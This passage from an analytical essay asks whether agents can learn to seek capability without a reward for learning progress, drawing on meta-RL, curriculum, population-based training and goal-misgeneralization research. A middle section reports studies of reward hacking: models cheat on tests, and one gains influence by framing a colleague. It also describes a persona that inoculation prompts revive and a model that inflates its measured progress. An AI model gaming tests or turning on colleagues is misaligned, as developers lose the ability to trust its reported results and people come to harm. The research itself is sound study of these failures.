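Christiano's reply has some force for learning progress, because the substitutes for progress don't reliably earn reward. Choosing B's door stops earning reward once the agent has mastered B, and seeking difficulty stops earning it on the coin flip. In varied training, a policy that followed measured progress would therefore do better than one that followed any of these substitutes. But measured progress can differ from actual progress. The theorem-writing model in *CompassPlay* raised its estimated progress by producing near-copies of a solved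 theorem, and a reward for progress could also leave a lasting tendency to raise the estimate in such ways.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes agents that care about the return on their current action from agents that care about being selected for deployment, even if that means less reward. Either motive could fit the same history of rewarded behaviour. Turner's argument therefore weakens the claim that a progress reward can create the disposition, since such a reward guarantees no particular aim. It also weakens the claim that only such a reward can do so, because task reward strengthens whatever accompanies success, which could include seeking skills.

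### One reward, different dispositions

Experiments with language models show that reward alone does not determine the disposition a model learns. These experiments use *inoculation prompting*, in which developers change the training prompts to ask for an unwanted behaviour, then remove the request after training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with supervised training, where a model imitates example answers. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by cheating. When the training prompt asked for code that would work only on that test, the model later cheated less on ordinary prompts than a model trained on the same answers without the request, apparently because it had learned to cheat when asked rather than in general. Unrelated instructions worked much less well.

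In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning, which is closer to the case at issue. They trained a Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass the tests by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Earning reward in a way the developers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. In some runs, they added a sentence to the prompt, such as one stating that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time, with or without the sentence.

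Jose and Stastny then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for a legal violation. Models that had learned to hack without the added sentence in training had become broadly *misaligned*, meaning they behaved harmfully well outside programming. They scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. Hacking models trained with the sentence scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Both groups of hacking models were rewarded for the same behaviour, but their wider dispositions differed.

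In another condition, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even under challenge. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was *more* misaligned than the ordinary hackers, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. A different set of documents, which linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, changed the model's later ethical answers as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could add a new association but not override the old one between hacking and bad behaviour. This explanation is tentative because they used only one model and one set of problems.

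Other results on inoculation in reinforcement learning are mixed:

- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller models cheated nearly 100% of the time in training with an inoculation prompt, and almost never once the prompt was gone.
- Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained several open models that reliably learned to hack but became misaligned only inconsistently. They found no clear benefit from inoculation. When a reader asked about this, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

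The unwanted disposition may also remain but appear only under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some models.

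In that supervised training, the model learned from answers it hadn't written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had produced itself. Under the original inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

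Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that telling an inoculated model "You are evil" easily revived the behaviour, and that mentioning code sometimes did too. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that revive it most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

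For premise 4, this means credit can produce a disposition tied to a context. A language model rewarded for choosing instructive problems might come to seek progress everywhere, or only when a prompt presents the work as practice. None of these experiments rewarded learning progress, so they don't show which is more likely. They do show that the same reward and behaviour in training can lead to either, and that testing in only one context could miss the difference.

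### The fallback: intrinsic seeking

Two other objections to the word "only" start from premise 1. First, seeking skill may raise ordinary task reward, so training could strengthen this disposition without any reward for progress, as might happen in meta-reinforcement learning. Second, an outer loop such as population-based training, or the teacher's mix of tasks, may shape an agent's dispositions without assigning credit to any choice to seek skill.

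A defender can accept that agents may learn to seek skill as a means to task reward and still hold the narrower thesis that only a progress reward can make the seeking *intrinsic*. Task reward strengthens practice where practice leads to success later. Where the skill has no further use, practice only reduces task reward, but the agent can still receive a progress reward for it.

But training does not always include cases where the skill is useless. An agent that has always had time to use its skills may practise to the end out of habit, which fits the behavioural definition of intrinsic seeking. In the earlier example with tasks A, B and D, if the agent always has at least ten attempts left when it chooses, this habit earns as much as practising only when there is time to use the skill, so task reward does not favour either.

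A few short episodes would create only a little pressure against this. With five attempts left, practising B earns 2.5 on average and repeating A earns 4.75, so the habit reduces reward by 2.25. If one training episode in a hundred is that short, the average loss is about 0.02 per episode, which noise could easily hide.

The fallback also assumes that an agent rewarded for progress will value progress for its own sake. In 2026 slides on what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx separates two demands on the concept: reward should supply the signals that update the learner, and it should be what the learner tries to achieve. A progress reward clearly meets the first demand. Turner and Christiano disagree about whether it also becomes the agent's aim. An agent might practise only because practice has been bringing it progress reward, and stop when it learned that the reward had ended,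 in which case its seeking would be instrumental after all.

A weaker version of the fallback is easier to defend. Task reward can produce practice for its own sake by accident, but it weakens the habit if training includes enough episodes in which the skill is useless. A progress reward can maintain the habit even in those conditions. In the round with five attempts, practising B raises the agent's success rate from 30% to 80%, a gain of 0.50, but lowers its task reward by 2.25. Training therefore keeps strengthening the useless practice if progress counts more than 4.5 times as much as success.

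## Exploration learned under ordinary task reward

An agent can also learn to explore because exploring brings it more task reward later. If what it discovers leads to more successes, and the algorithm credits those successes to the choice to explore, training on task reward alone will strengthen that choice.

Ordinary training offers few chances for this, because the agent makes one attempt at a task and then moves on to another. *Meta-reinforcement learning* offers more by giving the agent several *trials* of the same task in each episode. The agent keeps its memory across trials and loses it only when the task changes. The weights stay fixed within an episode, so the agent can improve from one trial to the next only by using what it remembers. The algorithm adjusts the weights between episodes, as usual. After training on many tasks, the agent becomes better at learning new ones.

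Credit must also pass from later trials to earlier ones. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an action at step $t$ of trial $n$ the credit

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from the rest of the current trial, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later trial $m$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between trials. If $\gamma$ is zero, an action gets credit only for what it achieves within its own trial.

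### When exploring pays

Suppose an agent can pull either of two slot-machine arms, and each pull is one trial. The known arm always pays 0.5. The unknown arm has a 0.4 probability of being one that always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays 0. One pull of the unknown arm is enough to find out which.

The first pull of the unknown arm earns 0.4 on average. After that, the agent stays with it if it pays 1 and otherwise goes back to the known arm, which earns an average of $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$ per pull. Over $H$ pulls, exploring is therefore worth

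$$0.4 + 0.7(H-1)$$

compared with $0.5H$ for always pulling the known arm. With one pull, exploring earns 0.4 against 0.5. With two it earns 1.1 against 1.0, and with ten 6.7 against 5.0. It costs 0.1 immediately and gains 0.2 on every later pull, so an agent that wants only payouts should explore if it has at least two pulls, and not if it has one.

This depends on repeated trials, memory and credit for later reward. If the program redraws the unknown arm before every pull, the last result doesn't help predict the next one. If the agent has no memory, it can't act on what it found. And if $\gamma$ is below 0.5 in an episode of two pulls, the discounted value of the later 0.2 gain is less than the immediate loss of 0.1, so training favours the known arm.

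For more complicated slot-machine problems, the best strategy takes into account how each possible result would change the agent's beliefs and later choices. That strategy is usually impossible to calculate exactly, but Binz and Schulz (2022) explain in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* that a network with memory can learn to approximate it by training on the sum of payouts.

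### Why training can get stuck

In practice, an agent may never learn this strategy, because exploring increases reward only if the agent already knows how to use what it finds. An untrained agent that pulls at random after its first pull averages 0.45 on later pulls, whichever arm it tried first. Trying the unknown arm first therefore reduces its reward by 0.1, and training discourages it. Even in long episodes, exploring earns more than always pulling the known arm only if the agent acts correctly on the result more than 60% of the time. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a robot chef that can learn to cook only once it has found all the ingredients, but has a reason to look for them only if it can already cook.

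Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, tested a similar problem with more arms, in which one arm always gave more reward than the average arm but less than the best. RL², a standard method that trains one policy on total reward, averaged a reward of 56.1. Thompson sampling, a classic hand-designed method, draws a random estimate of each arm's value based on the evidence so far and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. It averaged 123.3.

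Norman and Clune's own method scored 127.7. It trains one policy to exploit and another to explore, and the two share all their weights except those in the last layer. The exploring policy learns from trials after which the exploiting policy beats its best score so far. Its training signal is therefore close to learning progress, but the improvement comes from what the agent holds in memory rather than from changes to its weights.

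*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes another case, in which an agent must find treasure hidden in tall grass. It can search the grass, or it can climb a mountain to see where the treasure is and then go straight there. Several methods without exploration bonuses only learned to search the grass. With a bonus based on prediction errors during training, the agent learned to climb the mountain about 70% of the time.

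These results support a practical version of the argument for progress rewards. When exploring lowers immediate reward, an agent trained only on task reward may not learn to explore, even though exploring would earn more in the end, and an additional signal can help. But this difficulty depends on the task and the training method, so the results don't show that agents can never learn to explore from task reward alone.

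### A language model trained on reward alone

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether an agent would learn to explore without any exploration bonus. They fine-tuned a Llama language model with 3 billion weights to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards.

In the first test, the agent chose among three arms, each with its own fixed chance of giving a reward. After each trial, the program had a $1/n$ chance of replacing the arms, so each set of arms lasted $n$ trials on average. In the table, a score of 0 is the average result of choosing at random, and 1 is the result of always knowing the best arm.

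| Mean block length | Fine-tuned model | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

With a mean block length of 1, the arms changed after every pull, and the model did no better than chance. The decline in the rows above is harder to interpret, because even a perfect explorer has less time to use what it learns in a short block. The comparison with Thompson sampling, which ignores how soon the arms will change, is more informative. The model's lead over it was larger in blocks of 3 or 10 than in blocks of 30, so the model may have learned to explore less when information would soon be useless.

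The model also needed memory. In blocks with a mean length of 30, it scored 0.547 when it could see only the last 64 tokens of its history, but −0.052 when it could see only the last 32.

The second test was a small grid with a goal and several holes, where the agent earned more for reaching the goal sooner. The score was 0.670 with a mean block length of 30, and fell to 0.441, 0.254 and −0.050 with lengths of 10, 3 and 1. Cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.120, since each trial took up more of the memory than a single pull. In a typical run, the agent moved around widely at first and later kept to a route that worked. In other runs, it never found the goal, or found it by luck and stopped looking.

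Rentschler and Roberts also set the discount factor between trials to zero, so that no action got credit for later trials. The score dropped from 0.670 to 0.408 on the grid but, surprisingly, hardly changed on the three-armed bandit. They suggest that the model's value estimates vary with incidental details of its history, and vary most when it has little evidence. Picking the highest estimate would then work much like Thompson sampling. They have not confirmed this mechanism.

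If they are right, exploration can appear without any credit for its later benefits, which is a problem for premise 1. But this exploration would be closer to random exploration than to a disposition to seek capability. In the two-arm example, estimates that fluctuate around 0.4 and 0.5 would sometimes favour the unknown arm, even on the last pull.

The agent also never had to discover exploration for itself. Rentschler and Roberts trained it on recorded actions that a program had chosen uniformly at random, so the data already contained many examples of exploration and its results. This avoids the problem that Norman and Clune describe. The experiment shows that task reward can teach a network to explore when its training data already include exploration, but not that an agent trained on its own choices would learn to explore.

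### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind had already trained an agent from its own experience on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which trained in a version of XLand extended with rules for transforming objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube may replace them both. When the program hides these rules, the agent has to discover them by trying things out.

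The program chose tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Each episode had between one and six trials of 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA's only reward was for achieving its goal. Early in training, AdA also imitated a smaller agent, but neither agent had trained on self reward-play, which had rewarded the original XLand agents for changing their environment. That reward therefore can't explain why AdA experiments.

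More trials improved AdA's last-trial score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly as human players did. In one of these, AdA had to hold a black cube, but there was none. One hidden rule would create one, and another would destroy the objects needed to make it. AdA tried different combinations until it found the right one, then repeated it more efficiently in later trials.

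The Adaptive Agents Team call this "hypothesis-driven exploration". The phrase fits the behaviour, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that the network represents anything like a hypothesis. AdA failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, something that was very rare in its training.

AdA went on learning for longer when it was trained with more trials. Agents trained with up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. Agents trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory kept improving in episodes of more than half an hour.

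### A curriculum that strengthened learning within episodes

The Adaptive Agents Team also compared three ways of choosing AdA's training tasks. The first drew tasks uniformly at random. The second used a filter like the original XLand's, but compared the agent with a policy that did nothing instead of one that acted at random. The third was a form of Prioritized Level Replay, which favours tasks with high estimated regret. Both the filter and replay did much better than uniform sampling, whether the agent had one trial or many, and replay did better than the filter, most clearly with many trials.

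The replay method estimated regret from errors in the agent's value predictions in the last trial only. Errors in early trials may be large just because the agent is still exploring, but by the last trial they are more likely to mean that it hasn't worked out the task. Using only the last trial gave better results than using the first trial or the average of all trials.

Using estimated regret to choose tasks made AdA better at learning within an episode, even though AdA never received it as a reward. Premise 2 still holds, because only task reward reinforced the agent's choices. But the choice of tasks affects which behaviour earns that reward. Experimenting earns nothing extra on a task the agent can solve immediately, but it may be the only way to succeed when the rules are hidden. As training continued, both the filter and replay selected more complex tasks, including ones with more rules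 to discover.

This is good evidence that a curriculum-level signal can strengthen learning within episodes, but weaker evidence about learning progress in particular, because neither method measured it. Each comparison also used only one training run per method, although the Adaptive Agents Team report little variation between runs.

A better score also does not show that AdA would give up reward in order to learn. Norman and Clune note that AdA always maximised its reward in the current trial, and suspect that it would struggle where exploring means giving up reward. When AdA had only one trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials. In many of its tasks, trying combinations was also the quickest way to earn reward, so AdA lost no reward by exploring.

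### Language models with several attempts

More recent work gives language models several attempts at the same task. LaMer, a method from Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, allows up to three attempts and stops after a success. Between attempts, the model writes notes on what went wrong. The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in their tests, using the same 4-billion-parameter model for both. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

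| Task | First attempt, ordinary training | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, ordinary training | Within three attempts, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |

On Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better over three. This is consistent with the model giving up some immediate success for information. But a model that merely varied its attempts more might also do worse at first, and LaMer also trains the model to use its notes better. In Sokoban the whole puzzle is visible from the start, so the improvement there must come from planning better after a mistake.

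Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, reward the model only for the number of times it succeeds in three attempts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, and what it learned from repeated attempts carried over to two kinds of game it had not trained on. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, it succeeded on 59% of third attempts, compared with 21% for a model trained on single attempts and 27% for the untrained model. In a maze where it could see only its immediate surroundings, the corresponding figures were 55%, 45% and 22%.

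Its tendency to explore changed less. After a failed first attempt, it visited an average of 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 for the model trained on single attempts and 1.64 for the untrained model. Most of the increase therefore did not require credit between attempts. That credit may have mainly taught the model to use what it had found.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, go further and reward a language model for improving between attempts:

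$$R_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1})$$

Here $R(\tau_n)$ is the score on attempt $n$, and the first attempt counts as an improvement from zero. This rewards learning progress within an episode. Without discounting, these rewards again add up to the final score, so in the two-arm example with two pulls, only the second pull would count. It is worth 0.7 after exploring and 0.5 otherwise, so exploring on the first pull no longer lowers the total reward.

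Changing the reward made a large difference on WebShop. The model rewarded for improvement reached a 100% success rate, while one rewarded for its score on every attempt gained only about 0.8 percentage points from one attempt to the next. On household tasks in a text game, the two models had similar success rates, 91.4% and 89.8%. A progress reward may therefore be more reliable than cumulative task reward for teaching a model to learn within an episode. But these results measure success, so they don't show whether the model would also seek skills it had no use for.

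### Exploring when nothing can follow

Someone who thinks a progress reward is necessary could object that these agents are only good at learning, or that they explore only as a means to reward. The first objection fits AdA and the language models well, because a program assigned their tasks and none of them had to choose between an easy success and learning something new. The slot-machine agents come closer to seeking capability, because the known arm is an easy success and task reward can teach an agent to give up 0.1 now for more later. That is enough to reject the claim that only a progress reward can produce any capability-seeking. But these agents seek only a narrow capability, and by the calculation, they have only an instrumental reason to seek it.

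As with practice, the final trial can test whether their exploration is instrumental. An agent that still chooses the unknown arm with one pull left gives up 0.1 in reward for information it cannot use.

Psychologists use a similar test called the horizon task, which *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes. Players make four instructed choices between two slot machines, and then either one free choice or six. The experimenter compares the first free choice in the two conditions, because players have the same information but a different number of chances to use it. For example, the instructed choices may show a player one payout from one machine and three from the other. If the player then chooses the less familiar machine more often with six free choices left than with one, this suggests exploration for later benefit. *CogBench* (2024) applies the same task to language models.

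Binz and Schulz ran this task on networks trained only to maximise total payouts, with a limit on the information their weights could store. As they raised the limit, the number of choices left had a stronger effect on how much the networks explored the less familiar machine. People show a similar change during adolescence. Training on task reward alone can therefore produce exploration that depends on whether the information gained will be useful.

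An agent rewarded directly for information has no such reason to stop exploring. In *MetaCURE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) train one policy to explore and another to earn task reward. The exploring policy is rewarded mainly for experiences that help identify the current task. The program uses it in every trial except the last, then switches to the other policy, so the exploring policy doesn't have to learn when to stop.

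The final-trial test could be run on AdA, which receives the number of trials remaining as an input. But an agent that has not yet found a solution has to experiment even in the last trial to get any reward. For the same reason, it means little that Lin and colleagues' model visited new states in its third attempt after failing twice. A fair test would first let the agent find a solution with a moderate reward, while leaving an untried option with a lower expected reward in the current trial than that solution. The experimenter would then vary only the number of trials the agent expects to have left.

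| Tries the new option with several trials left | Tries it in the last trial | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | It explores for later reward |
| Often | Often | It seeks information for its own sake, explores from habit, or chooses partly at random |
| Rarely | Rarely | It does not explore at this price |

Adding an equally attractive option that teaches the agent nothing would help to identify random choice, because an agent choosing at random would try both options equally often. Rentschler and Roberts' agent would need further training before this test, because its blocks of trials ended at random, so it never knew which trial was the last.

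The narrower thesis, that only a progress reward can make the seeking intrinsic, predicts that agents trained on task reward will stop exploring in the last trial. Training may not teach them this, even though every episode has a last trial, because an agent that has already explored may have nothing left to discover by then. In the two-arm example, an agent that always tries the unknown arm first loses reward by doing so only in episodes with a single pull. If such episodes are rare, the habit could survive, like the habit of practising to the end.

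## Outer selection and the choice of training tasks

In all these cases, the algorithm credits later task reward to the choice to explore. But an agent can also acquire a tendency that receives no such credit. An outer loop such as population-based training copies the better agents whole, so it spreads whatever they have in common, even a tendency that the training inside each agent discourages. The mix of training tasks may also leave an agent pursuing something that never earned any reward.

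### Short-sighted learners in an outer loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, studies learners whose behaviour changes the data they learn from, a change the paper calls *auto-induced distributional shift*. For example, a news site's recommendation program can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built two small tests to see when a learner exploits this kind of shift. In both, the learner can do better later by doing slightly worse now, but its training objective covers only the present step.

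The first test is a prediction problem with two targets, both random numbers that average zero. On any single step, the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target will be exactly zero on the next step. If both targets normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average total squared error of 2. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second target has an average error of about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the error on that target and removes all the error on the other. Training that only reduces the present error won't lead to the higher prediction, which adds 0.25 to the error on the step when it is made.

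In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its rewards are as follows:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor is zero, so cooperating gets no credit for the higher reward that follows it.

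With plain training, learners passed both tests and almost never exploited the shift. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training without changing the loss or the rewards. At regular intervals, copies of the best 20% of learners replaced the worst 20%. Large populations then often failed both tests. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

This happened even though the program ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of each interval. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward is usually 0, while a habitual defector's is −0.5. Ranking agents by a single reward can therefore favour cooperators, although each would have earned more on that step by defecting. Krueger and colleagues found a second mechanism with an outer loop that added up rewards over the whole interval. There,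 cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, so the outer loop was counting later rewards that the inner training ignored.

Premise 1 is therefore false as stated. Cooperation spread even though it lowered the only reward the algorithm gave credit for. A defender of the argument could count the copying of whole agents as a kind of credit, but then premise 2 would fail in some cases, because a teacher's student could get credit in this wider sense for having improved.

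Plain training is not always safe either. With no outer loop and a discount factor of zero, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, produced mostly cooperative agents in 10 of 30 runs. Its average reward for cooperating came mainly from steps when the agent had also cooperated on the previous step. Agents became cooperative only from a favourable start, which included an invented memory of having defected twice in a row.

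### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. The program runs several instances of the environment and moves every learner to the next instance after each step. When a learner cooperates, the higher reward goes to the competitor that arrives next, so the program becomes less likely to copy the learner that cooperated.

In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with plain training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

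Context swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news site, in which each recommendation increased the reader's interest in similar articles and affected whether that type of reader came back. Selecting recommenders by accuracy made them more accurate sooner, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster, and context swapping had no clear effect on this. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the site came to differ, so the best recommendations for one copy's readers were no longer the best for another's.

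### Selection under a curriculum

These tests had no teacher, so applying their results to a curriculum is an inference. The two cases are closely parallel, though, because an adaptive teacher also makes a learner's future data depend on that learner's behaviour.

Suppose that a progress-driven teacher trains two agents on tasks A and B. Both succeed at A 95% of the time. One is stuck at 20% on B, so the teacher has gone back to giving it A. The other has reached 60% on B and is still improving, so the teacher gives it B in every episode. An outer loop could compare the two agents in either of these ways:

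| Basis of comparison | Stuck agent | Improving agent | Which agent the outer loop copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on current tasks | 95% | 60% | The stuck one |
| Success rate on a fixed test, half A and half B | 57.5% | 77.5% | The improving one |

Selection on current tasks could thus favour agents that keep their tasks easy, even if no agent plans to do so. Selection on held-out tasks, as in XLand, instead favours agents that have improved. XLand's measure did not depend on which tasks an agent was currently training on, although Stooke and colleagues revised it as better agents became available.

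An agent can improve without seeking to. It may be ahead of other agents because its teacher has better settings, and if the teacher assigns every task, the agent has few chances to choose practice. Selection could still favour a habit within tasks, such as trying out unfamiliar objects, if this gives the training algorithm more useful experience.

The effect could be stronger if agents chose their own tasks. In the hall with three doors, going through B's door earns 0.65 less than going through A's, but makes the agent better at B later. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Ordinary training discourages choosing B because the later gain comes after the episode ends, but an outer loop that tested agents on B could favour those that had practised it anyway. An agent could so become disposed to seek capability without being rewarded for progress.

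However, selection would have to outweigh the training inside each agent. In the unit tests, this required short intervals and large populations. XLand's program compared its agents only every 100 million steps, which gave ordinary training a long time to remove any behavior that lowered task reward, so any such effect in XLand was probably weak.

### Rewards that an outer loop discovers

An outer loop can also select the reward on which an agent trains. Evolution, for example, has produced animals that enjoy eating and playing. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), turned this idea into the *optimal reward framework*. A program trains agents on different reward functions, measures how well each agent does at the designer's objective, and keeps the reward function that gives the best result. That reward function may differ from the objective,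 because an agent with limited experience or computing power may do better at the objective when rewarded for something easier to learn from.

From this perspective, there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis place them on a continuum according to how directly they relate to evolutionary success. An animal can play simply because it enjoys playing, even though its ancestors evolved that enjoyment because play was useful.

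Early versions searched through possible reward functions one by one, which limited them to simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network with memory as the reward function and trained it by gradient. An agent starts each "lifetime" of many episodes with random weights, and its policy learns only from the network's rewards. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights $\eta$ to increase

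$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\right]$$

where $r$ is the ordinary task reward and the sum runs over the agent's whole lifetime of $T$ steps. The formula contains no term for novelty, information or learning progress.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes but moved between lifetimes. The network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then only for returning to it. A conventional bonus for rarely visited places also helped the agent explore, but kept distracting it after it had found the goal.

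A second test had three objects. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values for each lifetime. The learned reward led the agent to explore A and C in the first episodes, then to return repeatedly to whichever was worth more. It discouraged visits to B throughout, because B could never be the best object and learning its exact value was therefore not useful.

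The exploration depended on the period over which the outer loop measured return. When Zheng and colleagues scored the reward network by the return from single episodes instead of whole lifetimes, it did worse in the test with three objects. Visiting object A could lower the return in one episode but still help in hundreds of later ones.

These results do not contradict premise 1, since the learned reward did credit the agent's choices to explore. But they show that an agent can be rewarded for exploring even when no designer decided to reward it and the outer loop measured only task success. So showing that the developers did not reward curiosity is not enough to show that the agent's training did not reward it.

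The tendency to explore came mainly from the reward network. The policy couldn't carry information between episodes, so it relied on the network to track where the agent had been. The network could also train new agents that had different controls or used another learning algorithm. Removing the network would have left the policy with its latest behavior but stopped it from adapting its exploration to what it had found.

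### Learning what to practise

*How Should an Agent Practice?* (Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar method to learn a reward for practice. The agent alternates between matches, where it earns task reward, and practice periods, where its only reward comes from a second network. The outer loop adjusts this network to improve the agent's match results.

Let $\theta'$ be the agent's weights before a practice period, $\theta''$ its weights afterwards and $J$ its expected match score. The outer loop changes the practice reward in the direction that raises $J(\theta'')$. But the practice reward for that period can't affect $\theta'$, so this is the same as raising

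$$J(\theta'') - J(\theta')$$

which is the learning progress made during practice. The outer loop therefore optimises learning progress even though the program only measures match scores.

The simplest test was a corridor with rubbish at the left end and a bin at the right. The agent started with rubbish and earned 1 each time it delivered some to the bin. At the start of training, the best practice reward encouraged the agent to move right, towards the bin. After 200 matches, when the agent could reliably make one delivery, the best practice reward was highest when it was back at the left end with empty hands. This encouraged the agent to practise the next skill, returning for more rubbish, as a reward for learning progress would.

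In the video game Pong, the agent practised against a wall instead of an opponent, and in PacMan it practised without ghosts. In both games, it needed fewer matches to reach a good score than an agent that never practised. Agents that practised with a fixed random reward did very badly, so the improvement depended on learning the right reward. Practice was also better than spending the same time on more matches in Pong, but not in PacMan, probably because the agent couldn't learn to avoid ghosts by practising without them.

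The experimenters decided when the agent practised, and practising never made it miss a match, so the results don't show whether the agent would give up task reward to practise.

### Tasks that leave the goal open

Even without an outer loop, the choice of tasks can affect what an agent pursues. If two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training task, as in Turner's example of the red objects, the agent may learn either one. The difference appears only on a new task where the two goals lead to different behaviour. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was for.

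In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The agent had always been rewarded for reaching the coin, but during training, running to the right had worked just as well.

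Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level went on to find them anywhere. All of these experiments used the same reward for reaching the coin and differed only in the mix of levels.

### Regret and the wrong goal

If rare levels can correct the agent's goal, a teacher that finds them and presents them more often should help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using teachers that choose levels by regret. They define a *proxy goal* as one that usually leads to the same behaviour as the true goal, and a *distinguishing level* as one on which pursuing the proxy goal can lead to a worse result.

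Their first theorem is about training on a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops when the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If no more than 1% of levels are distinguishing, training can stop at an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This agent does as well as possible on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01. The theorem does not show how likely this outcome is.

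By the second theorem, an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the smallest achievable has a return within 0.01 of the best possible on any mix of the same levels. An agent that ignored the true goal would have high regret on levels where that goal requires different behaviour, and the teacher would keep choosing those levels until the agent stopped ignoring the goal. The guarantee requires a teacher that can find the highest-regret levels and a reward that is correct on them. The agent must also be able to tell which level it is in. Otherwise, there may be no single policy that is best on every level, and the guarantee is weaker.

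The experiments used three kinds of maze:

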